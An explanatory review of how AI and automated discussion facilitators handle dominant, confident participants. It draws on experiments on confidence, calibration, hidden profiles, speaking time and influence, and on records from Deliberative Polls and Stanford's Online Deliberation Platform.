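# How AI discussion facilitators should handle dominant, confident participants

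## Confident speakers, unsure speakers and what an AI facilitator does

A facilitator guides a group's discussion without arguing for any outcome. The work includes keeping time, inviting people to speak and summing up what they have said. Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, now do some of this work. An *AI facilitator* is a language model that takes part in a live discussion and guides its process by asking questions, summarising, inviting people to speak or giving reminders.

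Such systems are already in ordinary offices. Microsoft Teams has an agent called Facilitator which, according to Microsoft, writes notes during the meeting, records decisions and open questions, runs a timer for the agenda and answers questions in the chat. By December 2026 Microsoft (2026) had added note-taking from phones and in meeting rooms. Clubic's *Microsoft Teams prépare une IA qui pourra écouter vos réunions en direct* (2026), a French news report, describes another function, still in development, that will look for unanswered questions and signs of confusion in a live meeting and post in the chat unprompted. Facilitator also tags absent colleagues whose names keep coming up. Microsoft lists no feature for participants who say little or for those who say a great deal.

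People in a group seldom speak equally, and they differ in how sure they sound. An AI facilitator that sums up a discussion works mainly from the words, and a short, definite claim is easier to summarise than a hesitant one. Its summary may therefore favour the most certain speaker, and the group then hears that person's view again from an apparently neutral party. But people often sound sure because they know something, so a facilitator that cuts confident speakers short to prevent this may silence the best-informed member of the group.

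### Airtime, confidence, being right and influence

In a meeting, it is easy to confuse how much a member talks, how certain they sound, whether they are right and whether they get their way.

*Airtime* is a member's share of the group's turns, words or speaking seconds. The unit matters because someone who makes two long speeches has few turns but many words. *Participation inequality* is how unevenly airtime is divided among the members. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), an experiment with groups of three, measures it as the variance in the members' number of turns, which is zero when all three speak equally often. Members took fewer turns when an AI facilitator was present, and the facilitator's own messages made up for the drop, so the facilitator used some of the discussion time it was meant to share out. One version of it wrote about once a minute in a five-minute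 discussion.

*Expressed confidence* is how certain a member sounds, whether or not they are right. Members sound less certain when they use *hedges*, phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I'm not sure, but". People hedge to soften a disagreement politely as well as to express doubt, so a hedge is weak evidence that the speaker knows little.

*Calibration* is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. Someone who claims to be 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if 90 are right and overconfident if only 60 are. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* treats over- and underconfidence as a bias in how people monitor their own performance, so it distinguishes confidence from accuracy. Calibration can only be judged over many checkable answers, so neither a person nor a model can tell from one firm statement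 in a meeting whether the speaker's confidence is justified.

Listeners often defer to the confident speaker anyway, and this can be sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested the confidence heuristic, a theory proposed by Thomas and McFadyen. It holds that people generally express confidence in proportion to what they know, and that listeners who want the same outcome treat that confidence as a sign of knowledge. If both are true, the better-informed person persuades the other without needing to explain the reasons, which is useful when the reasons are hard to put into words, as in judging whether two faces look alike. In the experiments, the partner with the stronger evidence typically suggested an answer first. An early, firm proposal can therefore be informative, and a facilitator that discounts it loses some of that information.

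The heuristic breaks down when the speaker is badly calibrated. It also breaks down when interests diverge, and Pulford and colleagues give the case of a used-car dealer who promises confidently that a car will last five more years. Their own participants worked in pairs and earned money by agreeing on the right answer. Neighbours arguing about a street, or departments arguing about a budget, share only some of their interests, so confidence is a less reliable guide there. (The laboratory experiments in the next section show how far confidence and accuracy can part.)

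*Influence* is how far a member's view moves the other members or the group's result. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* uses a yes-or-no measure, in which a member has influence on a question if their private answer becomes the group's decision. Being correct and being confident each independently raised the chance of having influence. The measure is easy to apply, but it counts a member as influential even if they merely agreed with the majority from the start. If members rate a proposal before and after talking, an observer can see whose views moved and towards whom, but not why.

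A *dominant participant* is a member with far more airtime or far more influence than the others. It helps to check which of the two a writer means each time, because a member can have one without the other. A committee can let someone ramble for half an hour and then ignore them, or it can wait for one sentence from its most senior member and vote accordingly. A limit on speaking time would restrain the rambler but wouldn't reduce the senior member's influence.

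*Uptake* is a step between talking and influencing. A contribution has uptake when other members or the facilitator repeat it, answer it or build on it. In *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), an answer has uptake if the next speaker acknowledges it, responds to it or builds on it. Group talk is messier than a consultation, and replies often come late, so *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of 107 conversations in which groups solve chess puzzles, counts a reason as having uptake if a different player agrees within the next three utterances. The paper records only that the agreement followed the reason and does not claim that the reason caused it. Uptake still adds information to airtime, which counts a member's words even when nobody replies to them.

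### Facts that only one member holds

Ignoring a member's contribution harms a group most when that member knows something nobody else does. Psychologists study this with the *hidden-profile task*, a decision that a group gets right only if its members share facts that each holds alone. The task goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which explains the logic with a small example. Three people must choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all of equal weight. Everyone knows all four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore prefers B, knowing four facts for it and only three for A, although the group together knows seven facts for A.

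In their experiment, students in groups of four read about three invented candidates for student body president and then chose one. The best candidate had eight favourable points and each rival had four. In some groups every member read everything. In the others each member read only two of the best candidate's favourable points but all four of the unfavourable ones, so the group could get the full information only by pooling what its members had read. With full information, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best candidate. With the information split, 18 per cent of 38 groups did. Discussion did not correct this. In one version of the split, private support for the best candidate was 25 per cent before the discussion and 20 per cent after it.

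Stasser and Titus attribute the failure to sampling. People mention only some of what they know, so a fact that many members know is more likely to come up. Suppose each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has about a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30 per cent chance. Members also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer.

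All of that can happen without a domineering speaker, though one can make it worse. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, give three reasons why such facts stay out of the discussion. Members lose track of too many details, quiet members never reveal what they know, and the group settles on an early favourite before weighing the alternatives. Evening out airtime helps quiet members contribute, but it does little about overload and comes too late if a firm opening speech has already fixed the favourite. The task also has a correct answer by design, unlike many real decisions.

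### Three jobs for an AI in a group discussion

What a confident member stands to gain depends on the job the AI has.

A live facilitator posts or speaks during the discussion. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) separates process interventions, such as keeping time and managing participation, from content interventions, in which the facilitator adds information or its own judgement. The AI facilitator in the study handled only process. Its instructions were to make sure that everyone spoke and shared what they knew, and to keep a tally of pros and cons. It had no information about the options, posted every 90 seconds and replied whenever a member addressed it. These rules could still favour confident members. People who address the facilitator more often get more replies, and someone has to decide whether a point that began with "maybe" counts as a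 con in the tally.

Córdova and colleagues built a facilitator that could summarise, nudge quiet members, or play devil's advocate when agreement seemed to be coming too fast. In some groups it messaged one member privately, and in others it messaged everybody. A nudge can get a quiet member to talk, but it does not make the others respond. Summaries carry a different risk, because a group may treat the structure an AI produces as authoritative and settle on an interpretation too early (*Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, 2026). If one speaker dominated the early discussion, the group may settle on that speaker's framing. Even a facilitator that only manages the process can therefore end up *steering* the group, which means causing a shift in what it decides.

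**Summariser or drafter.** A model can also write the record afterwards, or draft a text for the group to approve. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect people to start tailoring what they say to the software. A speaker who wants a point in the notes can make it early, keep it short, repeat it and label it a "key takeaway". They write that "the articulate are gaining an invisible advantage over the wise", but theirs is an opinion essay with no figures on how many people do this. The point about timing has firmer support. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) compared model-written summaries of debates with what each speaker had said, and found that accuracy depended on when the person spoke. Claude models represented early speakers more accurately, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured those near the end, and every model except GPT-5 also represented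 those in the middle less accurately. So speaking first helps with some models and not with others, however certain the speaker sounds.

An *AI-drafted group statement* is a text that a model writes from members' separate opinions and that the members then rate or rank, so they don't have to compete for speaking time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known system for this, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each member writes a short opinion alone. One model drafts candidate statements, 32 for example, and another predicts how each member would rank them. Members can't interrupt each other, and Tessler and colleagues leave managing speaking time to other systems or to human moderators. But if the model misreads people who struggle to put their views into words, the result may still reflect the preferences of "more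 articulate participants".

**Ranker of statements.** The Habermas Machine also has to pick a winner from its drafts, and some other systems only evaluate statements. On Pol.is and Remesh, participants submit short statements and react to other people's, usually by voting, and the software groups people with similar opinions and shows where they agree or divide. Participants don't compete for speaking time, but strength of feeling can still affect the result, depending on how responses are combined. Suppose three members score statements X and Y from 0 to 10. Two give Y 6 and X 5, and the third gives X 10 and Y 0. X wins by total score, 20 to 12, but Y wins by rankings, two members to one. Tessler and colleagues note that systems which add up scores may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option, so the Habermas Machine combines rankings instead. However, rankings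 treat a mild preference and a serious grievance alike.

One product can do several of these jobs. Microsoft's Facilitator answers questions during the meeting and writes the notes, so a claim it picks up while answering may reappear in the notes.

### An invented example: closing a road

In this invented case, five residents discuss whether their town should close a road to traffic, in a chat with an AI facilitator. Each rates their support for the closure from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion.

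| Member | Share of words | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 25% | 7 | 8 |
| Chloe | 20% | 4 | 7 |
| Dev | 10% | 3 | 6 |
| Eve | 5% | 2 | 5 |

Ana speaks first and never hedges. Later, Eve says she isn't sure, but she thinks a bus for disabled passengers uses the road. Nobody else in the group knows this.

Average support rises from 5 to 7, and everyone else moves towards Ana's position. The numbers would look the same whether she talked the others down or made a good case. Perhaps the road is dangerous and Ana has read the accident reports. Perhaps the bus could easily take another street, and Eve moved from 2 to 5 because she realised this. Or perhaps nobody answered the remark about the bus, and four people changed their minds without knowing everything the group as a whole knew.

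Each of the facilitator's options had a drawback. It could have asked Ana to wait, but the group might have lost whatever she knew. Inviting Eve to say more would have singled out the member who had said least. The facilitator could have repeated Eve's point about the bus to everyone, but leaving out her hedge would have overstated her claim, and if it kept the hedge, the others might have passed over the point again. Asking whether anyone could check the bus route would have helped the opponents of the closure if Eve was right. Saying nothing would have left the discussion to Ana and Ben, who together produced 65 per cent of the words.

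## Laboratory experiments on confidence and influence in human groups

In the road example, nobody could tell whether Ana deserved her influence. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving groups questions with known answers, so they can check whether the member who prevailed was right. Their experiments suggest that following the confident member helps when members are about equally good at the task and the question doesn't mislead most people. It does harm when one member is much weaker than the other but sounds just as sure, or when nearly everyone shares a mistake.

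### A model of two people sharing confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays, one after the other. Each display had six striped patches and lasted 85 milliseconds. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person first decided alone which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer, and in most of the experiments they then learned whether it was right.

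The researchers measured each person's *sensitivity*, written s, by how sharply their answers changed as the contrast difference grew. Someone who notices fainter differences has a higher s. They then compared four accounts of what two people can tell each other:

- They share only their answers and in effect toss a coin when they disagree. The pair's sensitivity is the average, (s₁ + s₂)/2.
- They learn from feedback who is better and always follow that person, so the pair does as well as its better member.
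- They share what they saw and, separately, how reliable their eyesight is. The pair's sensitivity is √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better member's.
- They share only how confident they are on each trial. The pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, explain where the last formula comes from. Let d be the true contrast difference, positive if the odd patch is in the second display and negative if it is in the first. Each person perceives d plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and their sensitivity is inversely proportional to σ (s = k/σ, where k is a constant). Each person communicates one number, the difference they perceived divided by their own σ. Its sign gives their answer and its size gives their confidence. Over many trials this number averages d/σ and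 has a standard deviation of 1 for everybody.

The pair adds the two numbers and decides by the sign of the total. The total averages d(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂). If the two people's noise is independent, the variances add to 2, so the standard deviation is √2. The pair's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore d(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2, which corresponds to a sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

If the weaker member has a fraction r of the stronger member's sensitivity, the pair's sensitivity is (1 + r)/√2 times the stronger member's. The pair is therefore more sensitive than its stronger member only if r is greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

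If the stronger member alone would judge a display correctly 84 per cent of the time, a partner with 80 per cent of that sensitivity would be right 79 per cent of the time. Together they would have 1.8/√2, or 1.27, times the stronger member's sensitivity and would be right about 90 per cent of the time. A partner with only 20 per cent of the stronger member's sensitivity would be right 58 per cent of the time. That pair would have 1.2/√2, or 0.85, times the stronger member's sensitivity and would be right about 80 per cent of the time, so the stronger member would do better alone.

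Neither member exaggerates in this model. The weaker member's confidence varies as much as the stronger one's, but more of the variation is noise. When the weaker member says "I'm fairly sure," the partner can't tell whether that reflects a clear view of the patch or a random fluctuation.

The results fitted the confidence-sharing formula. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly degraded the image for one person, both or neither. Pairs whose images were equally good or equally bad again did better than their better member. Pairs with unequal images showed no reliable gain, and when one member's sensitivity was less than 40% of the other's, most pairs did worse than the better member alone.

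Two more experiments tested what the pairs needed to benefit. Fourteen pairs who saw each other's answers but couldn't talk gained nothing, even though they got feedback after every trial. Eleven pairs who talked but never learned the right answers did gain. That is encouraging for meetings, where people seldom find out soon afterwards whether they were right. But it would be a mistake to apply the 0.41 figure to a committee, because it comes from a model of two people making the same quick visual judgement. Bahrami and colleagues left open whether it applies more widely.

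### Questions that mislead most people

In Koriat's (2012) *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, students did the same kind of visual task alone, without any discussion, and rated their confidence in each answer. Koriat then matched 38 of them into 19 pairs for the analysis and, for each question, took the more confident partner's answer. That answer was right 69.9 per cent of the time, against 67.8 per cent for the better partner, and the rule beat the better partner in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9 per cent.

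Koriat first put everyone's ratings on a common scale, so that people who always sound sure did not win every disagreement. Nobody makes that correction in a live discussion. (The rule also worked on the uncorrected ratings in this experiment.)

The rule failed on other questions. Koriat reanalysed two experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. The experiments included many items that most people get wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across the 39 pairs.

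| Type of question | Better partner alone | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82 | 86 | 79 |
| Most people wrong | 27 | 20 | 32 |

On questions that most people got wrong, following the less confident partner worked better. Koriat's explanation is that people feel sure when the clues that come to mind all point the same way, and people largely share the same clues. Confidence therefore tracks how many others would give the same answer, which is usually the correct one. For example, the more confident person is more likely to be right about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

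In *When two heads are better than one* (2015), Koriat had pairs discuss their answers. Discussion further improved accuracy on questions where individuals did better than chance and further reduced it on questions where they did worse than chance. Pairs also became more confident in their wrong answers to these misleading questions, so a group's increased confidence after a meeting doesn't necessarily mean it has learned anything.

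This would be easy to act on if someone could tell in advance which questions mislead the crowd. Ralph Hertwig, in comments reported by the British Psychological Society, asked whether any cues identify them. If an outside observer can't tell which questions are misleading, Koriat's advice is that following the confident answer generally works. A facilitator is often in that position, though the advice assumes that misleading questions are the minority.

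### Equal weight for unequal skill

If a wide gap in skill makes joint decisions worse, pairs should listen more to the better member. *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures* (Mahmoodi et al., 2015) found that people in Denmark, Iran and China mostly didn't. According to Pacific Standard's *There’s a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*, all the participants were men, and each pair did 256 trials of a task like the one with the striped patches. When the partners disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and made the final decision.

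The researchers estimated how much weight people gave their partner's opinion and compared it with the best possible weighting. People gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight whatever the difference in skill, even when the researchers told them how large the difference was or paid them for joint accuracy. In Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), Bahrami gives the example of housemates choosing utility suppliers and dividing the bills. They are likely to give each other's views equal weight, although they might do better to listen more to a housemate who is far better with money.

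*Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, suggests that treating everyone as equal may avoid conflict or spread responsibility for a hard choice. Members of small groups also tend to match each other's confidence, which hides differences in ability. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) describes pairs becoming more similar in confidence over repeated trials. As a discussion goes on, how sure people sound may therefore reveal less about who knows what.

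These findings are a reason not to equalize members' influence by default, since people already weight each other's opinions too equally when skill differs. They don't count against evening out speaking time, because a group can hear everyone and still give more weight to the person who is consistently right, and it can hardly identify that person if some members never speak.

An experiment on a similar visual search task, *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, complicates the picture. The same pairs worked in two ways: in one condition they made private decisions before negotiating, and in the other they negotiated straight away. Pairs with unequal skill did better when they skipped the private decisions, because the more reliable partner then dominated the joint answer. Collecting private opinions first is an obvious way to protect people who would otherwise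 go along with a forceful colleague. Here it led pairs to give the weaker partner too much credit. (Whether it is *fair* to weight people by competence is a separate question from whether it improves accuracy.)

### Dominant people and perceived competence

In those pairs the right person took the lead, but this may be less likely in larger groups of people who don't know each other's abilities. PsyBlog describes two studies by Anderson and Kilduff (2009) on *trait dominance*, a personality tendency to be assertive and take charge. In one study, the researchers filmed groups working through maths problems in competition with another group.

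In an interview quoted in Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson said that the most dominant quarter of members gave answers 63 per cent of the time and the least dominant quarter 36 per cent. The two quarters were equally competent, but other members overestimated the dominant people's ability. On this account, dominant people gain influence by looking competent, so members may think they are deferring to expertise and see nothing to object to.

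This seems to conflict with the experiments by Pulford and colleagues, in which the partner with the stronger evidence typically proposed an answer first. The results probably differ because people spoke up for different reasons. Pulford's partners differed mainly in the strength of their evidence, so the one who spoke first tended to have the better evidence. In the maths groups, personality also affected who offered answers. A facilitator that treats the first or most frequent proposer as the expert will be right in settings like Pulford's but wrong in many others.

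Personality studies can't rule out that dominant people have some other quality that earns them respect. An experiment by Kilduff and a colleague, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Appearances Really Count When Rising to the Top*, helps with this because the researchers assigned people's frame of mind. They put some members in a "promotion-focused" state (keen to achieve gains) and others in a "prevention-focused" state (wary of mistakes) or a neutral one. Each group then had 20 minutes to rank 13 items by their importance to an imaginary start-up. Members in the promotion-focused state came across as more proactive and ended up with higher status in their groups, so a difference in mood at the start of a meeting can apparently be enough to affect status.

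### Arguments or confidence?

People who are right often have better arguments as well as more confidence, so when a confident member persuades a group, the argument may be the reason. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, separated the two effects using puzzles with provable answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people are tempted to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

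In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three such puzzles and then read a printed argument by an earlier participant. The text carried no tone of voice and no phrases that signal confidence or doubt, such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Participants with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for it. Nobody with the right answer switched in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

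The second experiment tested whether confident people are harder to persuade. In its logic puzzle, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes whether or not Linda is married, but 166 of the 185 participants in the analysis said it was impossible to tell. After reading one argument, 65 of the 166 changed their minds. The more confident half changed their minds slightly more often than the rest, 42 per cent against 36, although the difference could easily be chance.

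Students in Neuchâtel then discussed the same puzzle face to face in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 per cent before the discussion to 63 per cent afterwards. In all 11 groups in the analysis where at least one person had solved the puzzle alone, the group adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single solver persuaded the other members, who had all agreed on the wrong answer. In four, the most confident member was not one of the solvers.

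Confidence mattered more on one problem than on the others in the last experiment, with 151 French ten-year-olds. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10. When a group included a child who had solved the problem but someone else was the most confident, the group adopted the right answer in only 4 of 7 cases, compared with 11 of 12 on two other arithmetic problems. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who got the stamp problem right could do the sum but struggled to explain why €10 was wrong.

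Earlier studies reviewed by Trouche and colleagues also gave less support to the idea that arguments matter more than confidence. In a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs solved easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they were unsure. Trouche and colleagues reply that some "solvers" in multiple-choice studies had guessed, so they had no argument to offer. This may explain why a solver failed to persuade the group, but it doesn't account for members who understand the problem and stay silent. An invitation to speak could help them.

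It matters that people hear the reasons as well as the answer. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017), the correct but surprising answer to a puzzle spread through large groups when members could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A meeting summary that lists who favours what but not why would put members in much the same position as the groups that could only share answers.

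### Decision rules and questions of value

Nearly all of these tasks have a right answer, but many public questions depend on values, such as how much the better-off owe to the poor. If someone is very sure that need matters more than merit, no later measurement will show whether their confidence was justified. In discussions of such questions, a rule that trusts confidence according to its accuracy can be applied only to the factual claims that come up.

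For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker put 470 people into 94 groups of five, at two sites in the United States, and asked each group to choose the "most just" way to share out money that its members would earn later in the session. Options ranged from everyone keeping their own earnings to an equal split. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimous vote. Discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average, and separate microphone tracks recorded how long each person spoke.

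With five members, an equal share of the speaking time is 20 per cent. The average shares in the mixed groups were as follows.

| Women in group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

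In groups that decided by majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than an equal share of the time. Requiring unanimity closed most of the gap. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that unanimity shows members that every voice counts, because any one of them can block a decision. But unanimity helps whichever sex is in the minority. A lone man among four women took 28.9 per cent of the time under unanimity, the largest share in the paper's table. Under majority rule, the gap disappeared only when women outnumbered men four to one. The results for three-woman groups under majority rule did not fit the researchers' prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be noise.

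After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. When women were outnumbered, a woman got the most votes or tied for the most in 13 per cent of groups under majority rule and 25 per cent under unanimity. When women were in the majority, the figures were 73 and 53 per cent. No lone woman in a majority-rule group got the most votes. These votes measure perceived influence, and Karpowitz and colleagues deliberately did not study whose preferences won.

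Speaking time strongly predicted votes. In the researchers' model, someone with 30 per cent of the speaking time could expect about 1.8 times as many votes as an otherwise similar person with 20 per cent. People's prior confidence in their speaking ability had no clear effect once the model took speaking time into account. The researchers also estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59 per cent of the effect of group make-up and decision rule on the gender gap in votes. They did not assign speaking time at random, though, so people may have talked more because the others were already paying attention to them.

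Interruptions seem to be part of the explanation. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014) analysed this experiment further in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*. They found that when women were few and the majority decided, the interruptions women received while speaking were negative on balance. Those women then saw themselves as less influential, and so did others. The balance was positive under unanimity or when there were many women. A facilitator that only hands out turns would miss this, because a woman can lose authority during her own turn.

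The groups had no moderator, and the assistants who read out the instructions then sat apart. Karpowitz and colleagues recruited only non-Hispanic white participants. They suggest that a topic people see as more feminine, such as child care, might shrink or reverse the gender gap. They also note that human moderators often care more about airing a range of views than about giving disadvantaged members equal time and a chance to influence the others.

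## Records of real deliberations, including those run by an automated moderator

The groups that Karpowitz and colleagues studied had to reach a decision together, but many public consultations don't require participants to agree on anything. Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, are among the best documented of these. The organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for small-group discussions and question sessions with experts. They then survey everyone again.

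Researchers can tell from the surveys whose opinions changed and from the transcripts who spoke. In the event with the most detailed records, men and people with more schooling talked more, but groups did not consistently move towards their opinions. Researchers have looked much less at whether groups move towards members who sound sure of themselves.

### Movement towards advantaged members

A team of political scientists pooled 21 Deliberative Polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Eleven of the polls took place in the United States and five in Britain, and the rest covered the EU, China, Australia and Bulgaria. Groups usually discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the group's average opinion had moved towards the initial average of its more advantaged members, which they called *domination*. They did this separately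 with men, people with more schooling than the median participant, people with higher incomes, and people with all three advantages as the advantaged members.

The team put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Let A₁ be the group's average before the event, A₂ its average afterwards, and M₁ the advantaged members' average before. Domination is then

D = R × (A₂ − A₁),

where R is 1 if M₁ is higher than A₁ and −1 if it is lower. Suppose a group starts at 0.50 and its men start at 0.60. If the group ends at 0.53, it has moved in the men's direction and D is 0.03. If it ends at 0.47, D is −0.03. The measure covers the whole group, so D is also positive if the men become more extreme and the women stay where they were.

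Groups moved towards the advantaged members in 45 to 48 per cent of pairs, depending on the type of advantage. If the direction had nothing to do with advantage, the figure would be about 50 per cent. The average D was 0.008 for men, −0.013 for people with more schooling, almost zero for people with higher incomes and −0.015 for people with all three advantages. These averages are tiny. In a group of 20, D would be −0.015 if three people each moved 0.1 away from the advantaged members' position and nobody else moved.

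Participants did change their minds, and the average individual's opinion on an issue moved by about a fifth of the scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other, but some of this would happen without any discussion, because random error in a first survey exaggerates the differences between small subgroups.

The team credits the design of the events. Participants don't decide anything collectively, so they have less reason to go along with an emerging majority. Moderators discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion, so people hear reasons without knowing how many others are on each side. The organisers also draw a random sample of people and assign them to groups at random, so each group contains a range of opinions and experiences.

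This explanation is plausible, and it fits Karpowitz and colleagues' finding that changing the decision rule altered how much women spoke. But all 21 polls shared these features, so the comparison can't show which of them matters, or whether any does. One would also expect a result near 50 per cent if the briefings and experts changed people's minds and the small-group discussions had little effect.

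### How Stanford's automated moderator works

Human moderators originally ran the small groups. Since 2018, Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform has run video discussions without a human moderator, and more than 30,000 people had taken part by the end of 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform, which follows fixed rules, unlike the language-model facilitators in the next section. The platform uses AI in the background to produce transcripts, flag abusive language and track which arguments the group has discussed least.

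A typical discussion with 8 to 15 people runs as follows:

1. The platform mutes everyone. A member who wants to talk presses a button and, if nobody else is speaking, gets 45 seconds.
2. Anyone who presses the button during someone else's turn joins a queue that the whole group can see. Members who have just spoken can rejoin at the back.
3. A member can interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. That member then has to wait 15 seconds before interrupting again.
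4. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone sees a prompt to contribute. A member who has not spoken for about three minutes gets a private one, such as "We would like to hear what you think." Some prompts quote an argument from the agenda that the group has neglected.
5. Any member can propose moving to the next topic. The others answer privately, and the group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two. Otherwise the platform moves the group on once it has used 120 per cent of the planned time.

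If the software or a participant reports abusive language, the platform polls the other members and passes the result to human supervisors, who decide what to do.

These rules limit how long each turn lasts but not how many turns a person takes. If nobody else is waiting, a talkative member can speak several times in a row. The developers considered a weighted queue, which would have been slightly more equitable, but preferred a simple one because members could see how it worked.

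Because the platform doesn't summarise or rephrase what people say, it can't drop a hesitant remark or make it sound firmer than it was. But it does nothing if the group ignores the remark.

### Do the prompts work?

In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) tested the private prompts by comparing them with prompts that the platform skipped at random. Members asked to speak within 30 seconds after 10.4 per cent of the 27,899 prompts they saw, compared with 6.4 per cent of the skipped prompts. This is an increase of 65 per cent, or about one extra request for every 25 prompts. The test can't rule out that some of these people would have spoken a minute later without a prompt.

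The effect also wore off quickly. About 15 per cent of first prompts led to a request, but by the fourth, prompting worked no better than not prompting. Someone who has ignored three prompts probably has a reason that another prompt won't change.

To check whether people who speak after a reminder have much to say, Gelauff and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate contributions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as whether the speaker gave examples and whether the statement built on earlier ones. Contributions after a reminder scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher than contributions after a skipped reminder, which is practically no difference. In a check on 30 statements, GPT-4 came closer than single human raters to the average of the other raters, though groups of three humans came closer still. The ratings don't measure whether anyone responded, so it remains unclear whether reminders give quiet members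 more influence.

### Comparisons with human moderators

In an early comparison from 2023, participants were about as satisfied with an event on the platform as with an in-person event on a similar topic. But the two events had different participants, so a randomised Finnish trial summarised by Gelauff and colleagues gives better evidence. It assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This is reassuring for organisers who want to save money, but different kinds of people could have done the persuading in each group.

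The results of an audio-only trial in Nepal in May 2025 mostly matched the Finnish ones. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault stopped the platform from showing its prompts to speak, although the logs recorded them as shown. The Nepalese participants therefore presumably had the queue and the timer but no prompts. Anyone studying the prompts from that year's logs would wrongly conclude that they had no effect.

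Much of the research on the platform comes from Stanford, and some of it from the people who built it.

### Talk and influence in one automated event

*Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (Kim, 2025) examines one event on the platform, Shaping Our Future, held in May 2021. The participants were 664 young Americans, most of them students. They met in groups of about ten and discussed electoral reform on one day and climate policy and economic inequality on the next.

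Despite a 45-second limit on each turn, speaking time was very uneven. The average participant spoke for 208 seconds on day one, but 61 of 589 people never spoke and one person spoke for 1,069 seconds. On day two, 39 of 544 people never spoke, and the most talkative participant spoke for almost 27 minutes, which takes at least 36 turns.

The table shows how much longer some participants spoke than others, among those who spoke at all. The model controls for the other characteristics. For schooling, the comparison group is people studying for a bachelor's degree.

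| Participants | Day one | Day two |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 34% longer | 54% longer |
| White participants | 22% longer | 27% longer |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 30% longer | 54% longer |
| Less schooling than the bachelor's students | 5% longer | 26% longer |

On day one, people with less schooling had almost four times the odds of never speaking that the bachelor's students had, but those who did speak talked for slightly longer. An average for the whole category would hide how many never spoke.

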